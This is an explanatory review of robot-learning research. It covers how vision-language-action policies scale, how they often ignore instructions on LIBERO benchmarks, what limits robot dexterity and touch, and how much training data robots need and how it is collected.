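All of these models are small compared with the best chatbots. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models ranging from 2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion, and the largest did clearly better. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, slightly more often than a 2B model did after 50. In simulated kitchens that were new to the policies, models from 2B to 32B succeeded 43% to 46% of the time, while the largest succeeded 54.9% of the time. A real two-armed robot plugged in a phone charger in four trials in ten with a 2B model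 and nine in ten with the largest.

These results are the best evidence that a stronger general model makes a better policy, but the models compared differed in more than strength. DeepSeek's model belongs to a different family from the smaller ones, and in the kitchen tests it received more than twice as much input per observation. With so few trials, the charger result could be due to chance. A small VLM that had already been trained on a lot of robot data came close, with eight successes in ten.

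If the gains are real, they probably come from what the better general model has learned about images and space, rather than from better language skills. The charger task was the same every time, so there was little to understand. All the policies could grasp the charger and pass it from one hand to the other, and in the familiar layouts every failure came while inserting the plug. The action network also takes its input from halfway through DeepSeek's model, so the model never produces a word.

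Yu and colleagues froze all of DeepSeek's model, including its vision encoder, and still reached 96.1% on LIBERO, so freezing the vision encoder doesn't always ruin a policy. Either DeepSeek's encoder already captures the visual information needed for control, or the action network, which is much larger than VLM4VLA's, makes up for what is missing. Running on four data-centre chips, the policy takes only about 0.2 seconds to produce each batch of movements, so a very large model doesn't have to be as slow as Astra.

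### High scores without the instruction

A policy can score above 90% without using its instruction at all. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, removed every instruction from LIBERO and trained a policy on the pictures alone. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and this is how the policy did on each:

| LIBERO group | With instructions | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
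| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The difference comes from the scenes. In the first three groups, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can select the right task by recognising the scene. In the Goal group, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in every task, so the policy needs the instruction to determine whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Guessing among ten tasks would be right about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed success rate.

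Lian and colleagues express this with information theory. Call the picture v, the instruction ℓ and the movement a. Once the picture is known, the information that the instruction and the movement share is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v),

where H measures uncertainty. This can't be larger than H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture. If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", that uncertainty is zero, and the policy has nothing to gain from the words. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the words will usually fail.

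*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies trained on LIBERO, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Success rates could fall from about 95% to below 30% when the camera moved or the arm started in a different pose. π0, a well-known policy, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a new starting pose.

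Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 points, less than almost any other change, but this may have been because the policies paid little attention to the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task.

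*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a policy can score well on LIBERO by repeating memorised movements, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. Three policies that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% on some altered versions. When the instruction was replaced with "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. π0.5, the strongest of the three, succeeded on 38% of attempts at the Goal tasks after the objects were moved, while the other two dropped to zero.

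### Repetitive instructions in the training data

LIBERO's design makes the shortcut easy, and so does the data that robots learn from. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of VLA training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. People usually record robot data by repeating one task many times in one scene, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone.

Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for the unchanged LIBERO scenes, each possible with the objects already on the table. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It did best when the new instruction changed the action on a drawer (31.7%) or named a different object to pick up (29.3%). When the instruction named a different place to put the object, it failed in all 260 trials. Some of these failures may be failures of movement, since the new tasks can require motions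 that the policy was never trained on.

More varied data helped only partly. Demonstrations of a single new task raised π0.5's success rate on it from 3.75% to 90%. Demonstrations of five new tasks and one old one raised its success rate on the new tasks from 0% to 28%, and when Hou and Zhao mixed in all 40 original tasks, it reached only 4%. They adjusted only a small share of the model's parameters on one graphics card, so a larger training run might do better.

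Lian and colleagues changed the training objective but not the data. Their method rewards the policy for movements that reveal which instruction it received, and so penalises movements that are predictable from the image alone. On SimplerEnv, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same kind of VLM, which is good evidence that the original policy made poor use of its existing language ability.

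### What has improved since 2025

Later policies are much less fragile. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO tasks and tested it on all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus without further training. It succeeded on 80% of them. The table compares it with two of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025.

| Change to the task | π0 (2025) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (October 2026) |
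|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Different camera angle | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Different starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Different lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Rearranged objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

Rewording an instruction can't affect a policy that doesn't use it, so the 84% under reworded instructions doesn't prove that policies now follow them. OpenVLA-OFT already scored 81.5% on that test in 2025, and it did just as well on the object tasks with no instruction. The clearest progress since then is in handling a new starting pose, which has nothing to do with language.

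Adding misleading text to the instruction is a more telling test. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this to seven recent policies. Five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success rate, but the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and one other fell almost to zero, even with the mildest version. So OpenVLA-OFT doesn't ignore text completely, even though removing the useful words may make no difference.

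The same caution applies to ScaleVLA's result on LIBERO-PRO, where the 552B model averaged 45.1% and no smaller model got above 31.3%. Yu and colleagues changed the appearance of the objects and surroundings, but they didn't report the tests with moved objects or new tasks, which had produced most of the zero scores in 2025.

### Richer instructions in π0.7

The strongest evidence that language can still improve a trained policy comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learns from much more detailed prompts than "clean the kitchen". A prompt can also name the next step, such as "pick up the peeler", and give the intended speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot makes a mistake. It can include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model supplies while the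 robot works.

These labels let the policy learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. A policy trained on both careful and sloppy folding without labels learns something in between, whereas labels let it learn what sloppy folding looks like and still fold carefully when prompted for top quality. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry, starting with the best 30% of their recordings and adding worse ones in stages. The policy trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, while the one trained without them could get worse.

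π0.7 also follows instructions that contradict its training data. In that data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models, which tended to fall back on the usual routine. For another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the generated pictures were essential, so words alone weren't always enough.

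A person can teach π0.7 a new task by talking to it. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but π0.7 could do it when a person gave it instructions one at a time, such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person. This works only because the policy can follow short commands in situations it hasn't seen, which π0.5 mostly failed to do in LangGap's tests.

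π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. These are the company's own tests, and Ai and colleagues admit that in such a large dataset it is hard to say which tasks are really new. The improvement didn't depend on a giant language model either. π0.7 uses a VLM with 4 billion parameters, about the size at which gains levelled off in RoboSeed, and the main changes were in the data and its labels.

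### Whether language has stopped mattering

Language may still matter for robots, even if better VLMs don't make better policies and policies can succeed while ignoring their instructions.

The claim about better VLMs holds fairly well up to about 30 billion parameters, but ScaleVLA is evidence against it for much larger models. The claim also concerns VLMs as a whole. The general tests in VLM4VLA cover diagrams, mathematics, counting and locating objects as well as language. These studies can't rule out a benefit from language alone, because none of them varied language ability while holding vision fixed.

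The claim about ignored instructions is true only where the image reveals the task. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, where it doesn't, ignoring the instruction lowers the score by nearly 90 points. A robot that fetches soup when someone asked for tomato sauce has failed to follow an instruction, whatever its score. For that person this is still a language problem, but a VLM with a larger vocabulary won't solve it. The cause is in the robot data, since a VLM that can describe both cans can already tell the words apart.

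The benchmark instructions are also much easier to understand than real requests. Most of the tests were simulated, and the tasks were short, such as "put bowl on stove". None involved a request like "make the kitchen look decent before the guests arrive". An orchestrator could break such a request into short commands, but a better orchestrator doesn't help if the policy ignores those commands and does whatever it usually does in that kitchen.

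The evidence suggests that improving only the VLM's language ability would do little for a typical VLA, because the policy doesn't yet fully use the language ability it has. Linking words to movements more reliably would help, and that depends mainly on how varied and well labelled the robot data is.

How much it matters that a policy ignores its instruction depends on the setting. At a factory station where an arm does the same job all day, the image determines the task, so a policy that ignores its instruction works just as well. Warehouse picking is similar as long as the system only has to move whatever is in the bin. In a home, a person might want the same table cleared, set or wiped, and the image alone doesn't show which.

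## Dexterity: hands, touch and control of contact

Dexterity is the ability to move and reorient objects through controlled contact, which takes both force and touch. It differs from precision, strength and speed. The industrial arm in *ContactDP* (2026), a study of plugging in connectors, is precise, because it returns to the same position to within 0.03 millimetres. An upgrade to the robot in ByteDance's *GR-RL* (2025) made it stronger, raising the weight its arms can lift from 1.4 to 3.15 kilograms. Neither precision nor strength helps a robot that can't detect that a plug has tilted in its grip. A robot can also be dexterous but slow, such as one that takes six minutes to plug in a cable without damaging it.

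Robot arms are often precise enough already. *OV-PEAR* (2026) added errors to a robot's starting position before it inserted a USB plug, and the robot succeeded every time if the error was at most 3 millimetres and 1 degree. The arm in *ContactDP* has a positioning error of 0.03 millimetres, a hundredth of that distance. In normal use, the *OV-PEAR* robot still failed some insertions because the plug shifted in the gripper after the grasp or jammed against the socket.

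### Why contact is hard

A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without consequence, as Rivière and Denain point out, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. Once a robot touches something, errors in position turn into forces. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with stiffness k, and a surface stops it a distance d short of its target. The arm then presses on the surface with a force of

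F = k × d.

If a robot arm's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, a position error of 3 millimetres produces 30 newtons of force, roughly the weight of three litres of water. At 500 newtons per metre, the same error produces 1.5 newtons. Engineers can set the stiffness in software, a method called impedance control. But if a tight connector needs 15 newtons to go in, the softer arm has to aim 30 millimetres past the point where the socket stops it, and if the plug then slips off the socket, the arm lurches forward.

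Contact can also change within tens of milliseconds, far faster than GPT-6 Astra can make a decision. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore had Astra choose each movement while a fast controller split it into small steps, skipping any step that would push harder than a set limit. In simulation, this combination inserted a tight peg in 8 of 10 trials, but it failed all 10 when they made the arm stiff and removed the force limit. The same change raised peak forces across four contact tasks from about 10 newtons to 29. Both conditions used the same model, so its understanding can't explain the difference.

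Cameras help less during contact. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, for example, its fingers and the socket hide the parts it needs to see. A force sensor only partly makes up for this. A rising force could mean that the plug is entering the socket or that it has hit the casing, and the robot needs an image or knowledge of the task to tell which.

Cloth and cable are harder still because they change shape. Six numbers are enough to describe where a rigid plug is and which way it faces, but a cable needs more because it can bend anywhere along its length. In *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), a robot pushed the cable's metal terminals into their housing in 49 of 50 trials once the cable was lined up. But it got the cable ready only 86% of the time, and the whole process succeeded in 67 of 80 trials. Similarly, according to *TouchGuide*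 (2026), a shoelace that the robot has just pulled through one eyelet often points the wrong way for the next, so the two arms have to keep adjusting it.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. His earlier companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

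Makers of humanoids promise a machine that can take over manual jobs without any change to how the work is done. Brooks argues that this requires human-like manipulation, which depends on a rich sense of touch. But the companies train their robots mostly on video and recorded motion. Figure had announced that it would teach new skills from first-person video of people, and Tesla was reportedly fitting workers with helmet and backpack cameras. Brooks concludes that robots trained this way will not become dexterous, because the data leave out touch.

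He also argues that where machine learning has succeeded by using more data and less theory, engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the right signal. Speech recognition uses sound processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image recognition uses networks partly modelled on animal vision, and language models start from text that engineers have split into meaningful pieces. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

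Brooks's evidence about touch comes mainly from physiology. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch, including some that detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see her hand and feel forces in the rest of it.

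A demonstration with one woman and a box of matches is weak evidence, but there is now a controlled experiment on robots. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) had people control a simple robot finger that always let them feel the overall force. In some trials, a pad of 32 tiny inflatable bumps also pressed on the person's fingertip to show where the robot's finger was being pressed. Twelve people used the device to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without looking. With the pad active, they overshot less and their movements were closer to those they made with a bare finger. Ten others used the device to roll a peg back and forth, and they slipped off it less often with the pad active.

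Kota and colleagues then trained a robot policy on each kind of demonstration. The policy succeeded 92.3% of the time when the demonstrators had felt the pattern of touch and 63.2% when they hadn't. So a lack of touch can hurt a robot's performance through its training data, when the people demonstrating a task can't feel that pattern.

Brooks's historical argument is weaker. Three successes with carefully prepared inputs don't show that such preparation is necessary, and a large enough model might infer from images the information that touch would provide. One reader of his essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could pick out one object among several in a bag's inside pocket. When another reader suggested that other sensors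 could replace touch, he said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary colour cameras, so the disagreement is about how much cameras can reveal about force.

### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, thought that robots trained on demonstrations were limited to tasks that need little force feedback, finger control, touch or precision. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), he set 15 household tasks that would take robots beyond those limits, with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each of five events. For example, he intended using a key to require shifting it within the hand, and peeling an orange to require strong but careful fingertips. Brooks cited the list as a sample of what humanoids would have to do.

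Within months, Physical Intelligence had attempted most of the tasks with simple grippers. The company reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it trained its existing robot model further on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots won gold in three of the five events, for using a key, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door, and silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog poop bag. The average success rate was 52%, and on average the robots got 72% of the way through a task.

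When Holson visited the company, he learned that the robots had no force sensors. He told Scientific American that he had expected the tasks with the key and the peanut butter to require them. Instead, the policy can estimate force from wrist-camera images of the rubber on the fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

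This weakens Brooks's premise that records of images and motion leave out what a robot needs, because images contain some of the information about force, at least when a camera sits close to the fingers. But Physical Intelligence's data came from people operating the robot, so the cameras showed the robot's own fingers deforming. A video of human hands shows much less of this, so the Olympics are weak evidence on whether Figure's and Tesla's plans to learn from such videos will work.

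The results don't refute the premise about human touch. People don't fail half the time at spreading peanut butter, and Holson's rules allowed robots ten times as long as he took. A wrist camera also can't help much when a robot has to find keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do that. The key task also didn't require much of the robot's fingers, because the robot picked the key up from a table. Holson had wanted the keys dropped into its hand.

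Physical Intelligence also gave a standard VLM the same kind of further training, without first training it on a large amount of robot data. The model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, so its general knowledge did not help much with physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

### Laces, plugs and cloth

The Olympics mostly tested whether a robot could do a task at all. Some other tasks that involve difficult contact have been measured better. *GR-RL* covers shoelaces, and several groups have measured how reliably robots plug in cables, for example in *GaP* (2026). Pandaily's *World’s First* reports on a humanoid that connects test cables to battery packs at the Chinese manufacturer CATL. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric in garment factories.

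| Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Threading a shoelace through several eyelets (*GR-RL*) | 83.3% | About 5 times slower than a person |
| Four kinds of rigid connector (Rivière and Denain) | 100% | 27 seconds each |
| USB-C cables (*GaP*) | 93% | About 30 seconds each |
| 15 kinds of connector, with Astra (Shan and colleagues) | 90.7% | 378 seconds each |
| Battery test connectors at CATL (Pandaily) | Over 99% (company figure) | Pace of an experienced worker |
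| Separating fabric, one fabric type (Xinhua) | 97% (company figure) | No figure given |

The lacing result is the most informative about what limits robots, because ByteDance's researchers improved performance in stages on the same task. A policy that imitated all the human demonstrations succeeded 45.7% of the time. Even experienced operators hesitate and miss the eyelet, and the policy had learned their mistakes. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, and removed the parts of the demonstrations where that estimate dropped suddenly. Success rose to 61.6%. Adding mirror-image copies of the data raised it to 72.7%, and letting the robot practise by trial and error raised it to 83.3%. Better training nearly doubled the success rate without a better hand or any sense of touch. The policy's only inputs besides the instruction were camera images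 and the positions of the robot's joints.

Google DeepMind's robots have also laced shoes, taking about four times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain report a success rate of 70% after 2,000 demonstrations when the shoe was set up neatly, but only 40% after 3,000 when it wasn't.

Results for inserting connectors depend heavily on what counts as the task. In Shan and colleagues' trials, the robot was already holding the plug. In *GaP*, the robot touches the area around the port, then tries positions within a one-centimetre square until the plug moves in by more than 3 millimetres under light pressure. The robot succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts. When it had to fill seven ports in ascending order, it made 32 of 35 insertions but completed only two of the five sequences.

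*Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) reports a 92.8% success rate across five connectors after about an hour of demonstrations, but describes this as too low for industrial use. Specialised systems can do better. *MCFR* (2026) describes a system built for one family of parts, tiny smartphone connectors, which inserted eight types with an average success rate of 99.25%, or three failures in 400 trials.

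CATL's robot has the harder job of handling flexible cables. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*, it adjusts its force as it pushes a connector in and checks whether the connection worked. CATL says the robot's daily output is three times a worker's. Its pace is about the same, so it presumably works longer hours. If CATL's figures are right, a robot that does little else can already match people at a delicate contact task.

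The fabric robots come from Aitu, a company whose general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little doesn't hold it. The company says more than 98% of the sewing that follows meets quality standards. But the figures cover only one product category and one fabric, and Lou says adapting to unfamiliar materials is still a key technical problem.

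With force readings and a suitable controller, Astra, a general model, succeeded in every connector trial with large, loose plugs and in 78% of trials with the tightest or smallest ones. It also peeled vegetables, wiped a whiteboard and wrote on it, succeeding in all 10 attempts at each task. These results are far better than its early scores on precision tasks had suggested.

Shan and colleagues gave Astra a written procedure for each task, explaining how to interpret the forces and what to do at each stage. Without it, Astra failed all 10 simulated insertions. Hiding the force readings seemed to matter much less, since Astra still succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 8 of 10 with the readings. But Astra usually lined the peg up until it slid in when it had the readings, whereas without them it succeeded only by pushing hard at the end, which could damage a real connector.

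A policy can also use force readings directly. In the same simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 60 trials with cameras alone and 37 of 60 with cameras and force readings. This difference could be due to chance.

Astra was still slow. Each real insertion took six minutes, about 90% of which Astra spent deciding and observing. When Astra repeated one insertion 10 times in a single conversation, on a faster service, the average fell to 96 seconds, which is still more than three times as long as the specialised robots took.

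### People working through robot hands

A robot's body can do at least as much as a person can make it do by teleoperation, and robot hands can sometimes do far more.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, had people operate robot hands in seven tasks, such as turning a block within the hand or picking up a hammer and using it. The usual method copies the operator's finger positions to the robot's fingers. Using this method with a five-fingered hand, operators succeeded in 27% of attempts to turn a rectangular block, 7% of attempts to turn a cylinder and none of the attempts with a hammer.

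Li and colleagues then changed only the control. The operator's movements now set targets for where the robot's fingertips and the object should go, and a trained controller moved them there. The controller had learned to do this by trial and error in simulation, including when to let go with one finger and hold on with the others. With the same five-fingered hand, success rose to 80% for the block and the cylinder and 67% for the hammer. Success averaged 75% over all seven tasks on two kinds of hand, so the hands had already been capable of the movements.

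This controller had no touch sensors either. But a motion-capture system supplied the object's exact position, which is much of what a person learns through touch. A robot in a kitchen has only its own cameras, and its fingers block their view. The experiment supports the idea that other information can replace touch, but it doesn't show that a household robot could get that information.

In other studies too, control is often the tighter limit. In *NestDex* (2026), operators using an ordinary method couldn't produce any usable demonstrations of moving objects with tongs. With a controller that helped coordinate the fingers, they produced enough to train a policy that did the task by itself. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), a controller that corrects contact forces raised success at fitting a gear from 28% to 44% for novices and from 80% to 90% for experienced operators, but novices did slightly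 worse with it at inserting a peg. Practice mattered more than the controller, which is another reason not to assume the hand is at fault when an operator fails.

People controlling robots with simple grippers can do a great deal, but slowly. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in about 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds through a robot with the best of the methods compared, although they succeeded in all 40 attempts with that method. They were about four times slower through the robot, which is close to the gap between people and the robots that lace shoes. Folding a towel took 157 seconds with the same method and 234 with virtual-reality controls. A policy that imitates slow demonstrations will tend to be slow as well.

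Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence draws the strongest conclusion from results like these. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables or cooked years ago if they had been intelligent enough. His company develops that intelligence, so his view is unsurprising, but the experiments mostly support it.

They don't support him everywhere. Physical Intelligence's own gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool, and a better policy wouldn't have changed that. The body also limits what an operator or a policy can sense, which is why Kota and colleagues could improve performance by adding touch. Control is usually the tighter limit on tasks that current grippers and hands can physically do, but the hand itself can be the tighter limit on tasks that require small,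 strong or sensitive fingers.

### Hands and touch sensors in 2026

Most robots at work still use one of two simple hands, either a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or a suction cup. The German company Schunk alone sells more than 1,000 varieties of the parallel gripper. In 2025 Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers that were strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

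Research hands have plenty of joints. The two in Li and colleagues' study have 16 and 22 independent movements, and Tesla's Optimus hand has 22. But more joints are only useful if someone can control them. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with a 22-jointed hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other, and he ended up using the gripper for most tasks. The new controllers could make hands with many joints more useful.

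Touch sensors have also improved. Shan and colleagues' gripper had a commercial sensor on each finger that measured how the object twisted in its grip. Kota and colleagues used a camera-based sensor that records the pattern of contact across a fingertip. But few systems relay such patterns to the person demonstrating a task. Kota and colleagues believe theirs was the first to relay them from a robot's fingertip to a human one, and it worked with a single finger that moved in two directions. This fits Brooks's complaint that nobody can record touch and play it back as easily as sound.

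Robots can fail even with good sensors. In *Touch2Insert* (2026), a robot felt the shapes of a plug and its socket to line them up. It inserted a Lightning connector in all 20 attempts but a USB-C connector, which has a tighter fit, in only 13 of 20.

Wear is a bigger worry for touch sensors than for cameras, because a touch sensor has to rub against things to work. Holson calls touch sensors delicate, expensive and far behind cameras. Shan and colleagues had to limit how tightly their robot gripped to protect the thin membrane on its sensors, so small plugs sometimes slipped.

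Laboratory trials are also too short to show much about wear. Shan and colleagues' main test consisted of 150 insertions. Xinhua reports that in a trial at a Chinese electronics manufacturer, another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours. A touch sensor that survives the laboratory test might not last one shift. Xinhua also lists heat and component life among the problems of continuous factory work.

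Factories and warehouses can avoid many of these difficulties by changing the job. A factory can fit its robot with a gripper made for one connector and replace the worn parts on a schedule. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction cups have developed together in warehouses, because a suction cup can pick up a soft parcel faster than any other kind of hand. A household robot can't rely on such arrangements, because household objects won't be redesigned for it and the same hand might have to button a shirt, scrub a greasy pan and find a key at the bottom of a bag.

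## Training data: how much robots need and how it is collected

For many tasks, the robot's hand is already good enough, but the program that controls it isn't. That program, called a policy, learns from recorded movements, so robots may be clumsy mainly because too few recordings exist. Language models could learn from text people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record robots handling varied objects. Companies now have to make that data themselves.

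### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported by then held about one year of data.

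Goldberg's editorial gives no word count, but his reading speed implies one. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), he counts only text and assumes 238 words a minute:

238 words × 525,600 minutes a year × 100,000 years ≈ 12.5 trillion words.

Language models process text in fragments called tokens. A common rule of thumb is three-quarters of a word per token, which makes about 17 trillion tokens. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 300,000 years to read that much, three times as long as someone who read nonstop.

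Goldberg says he is exaggerating a little to make a point. He expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually but doubts they will arrive soon.

The one-year figure was soon out of date. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours (31 years) of recorded manipulation in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours (114 years) of first-person video of people. If such video counts as robot data, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold.

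### What an hour of data is worth

Robot video contains more irrelevant detail than text does. Nair points out in *Scaling Blind* that the writer of a sentence has already decided what matters and left out the rest. He estimates that a token carries about ten bits of information. A video frame might hold a few hundred bits that matter for the task, such as the pose of the hand and whether it is touching the object, among a million bytes of texture, lighting and camera shake.

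By those rough numbers, 17 trillion tokens hold about 170 trillion bits. A robot that recorded ten frames a second, with 300 useful bits in each, would take about 1,800 years to record as much.

That surely overcounts the robot's data, because each frame is almost the same as the one before. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog itcanthink, counts each frame as only one useful token and assumes that at least nine-tenths of the recording time is wasted. At that rate, 17 trillion tokens would take more than 500,000 years to collect. Two defensible guesses about the value of a frame therefore give answers that differ by a factor of about 300, and Goldberg's estimate falls between them. His estimate is good evidence that robot data was scarce in 2025, but a company can't use it to decide how much to collect.

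It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models do. Goldberg thinks they may need more. He told 80,000 Hours that English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, one after another, whereas there are vastly more ways to move through space. But most robot policies start from a VLM that already recognises objects such as cups and drawers, so the robot data mainly has to teach movement.

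### Buying 876 million hours

If Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is right, the job requires 876 million hours of recording. A station that runs 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 2,000 hours a year, so the job would take 44 years with 10,000 stations or 4.4 years with 100,000. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, labor would cost about $17.5 billion in either case.

Equipment would add to that. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, by itcanthink, puts the price of a teleoperation kit with four arms at a little over $30,000, so 100,000 kits would cost about $3 billion. Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week in late 2025 and said the rate was rising. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting the data would take about 1,700 years, so the plan requires an operation nearly 400 times as large.

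The blog's own plan is much cheaper. It has a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens, which would take 70,000 robot-years to collect, or 70 years with 1,000 robots. The blog divides this by ten because each hour of robot data would come with ten hours of simulation, and by ten again because it would also come with ten hours of human video. Collection would then take 0.7 years and cost perhaps a billion dollars. But one hour of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 hours, not 100, so if an hour of each kind is equally useful, collection would take 3.3 years. Someone with enough money could still buy that much data.

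Variety is harder to get. In Nair's example, one person folding shirts for an hour adds as much to the total as a hundred people working in a hundred kitchens for a hundredth of an hour each, but the two teach a robot different things. A hall with 100,000 identical stations would mostly produce repetitive data, like the hour of shirt folding. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) cites an experiment in which the variety of objects and places mattered more than the number of demonstrations.

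Generalist also says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, though its evidence is thin. It compared eight training sets from three suppliers, and the resulting prediction errors differed by only about 5% on each group of tasks. It reports no robot trials for that comparison.

### Teleoperation

Teleoperation records exactly the actions a policy must learn to produce, on the same robot body. But the work is tedious, and eight hours of it yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg complains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first large policy, π0.

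More demonstrations of the same task also stop helping at some point. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a robot that folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160 hours. The remaining failures began in situations that the robot's own mistakes had created. The demonstrators were better at folding and never got into those situations, so more of their demonstrations would not show the robot how to recover.

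To correct a robot policy's mistakes, developers let the robot work, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and train the policy on the corrections. They can't collect this data in advance because each new policy makes different mistakes.

Precise tasks need far more demonstrations. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many it took to reach a given success rate at inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. The number N fitted the formula

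log N = a + b / (P − c),

where P is the error that the task allows and a, b and c are constants. In the simplest case, with a and c both zero, halving the allowed error squares the number of demonstrations, for example from 100 to 10,000. The demonstrations came from computer programs, so the constants won't carry over to people teaching a real robot. If the general shape does, brute force is a poor way to teach a robot to plug in small connectors, and a force-limiting controller or a purpose-built gripper may save more data than any recording hall can supply.

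### Handheld grippers and wearables

People can collect training data without a robot by doing the task themselves with a handheld or wearable gripper like the robot's, which has a camera attached and records its own path. Generalist uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands" and has collected over half a million hours of data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained a policy on more than 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

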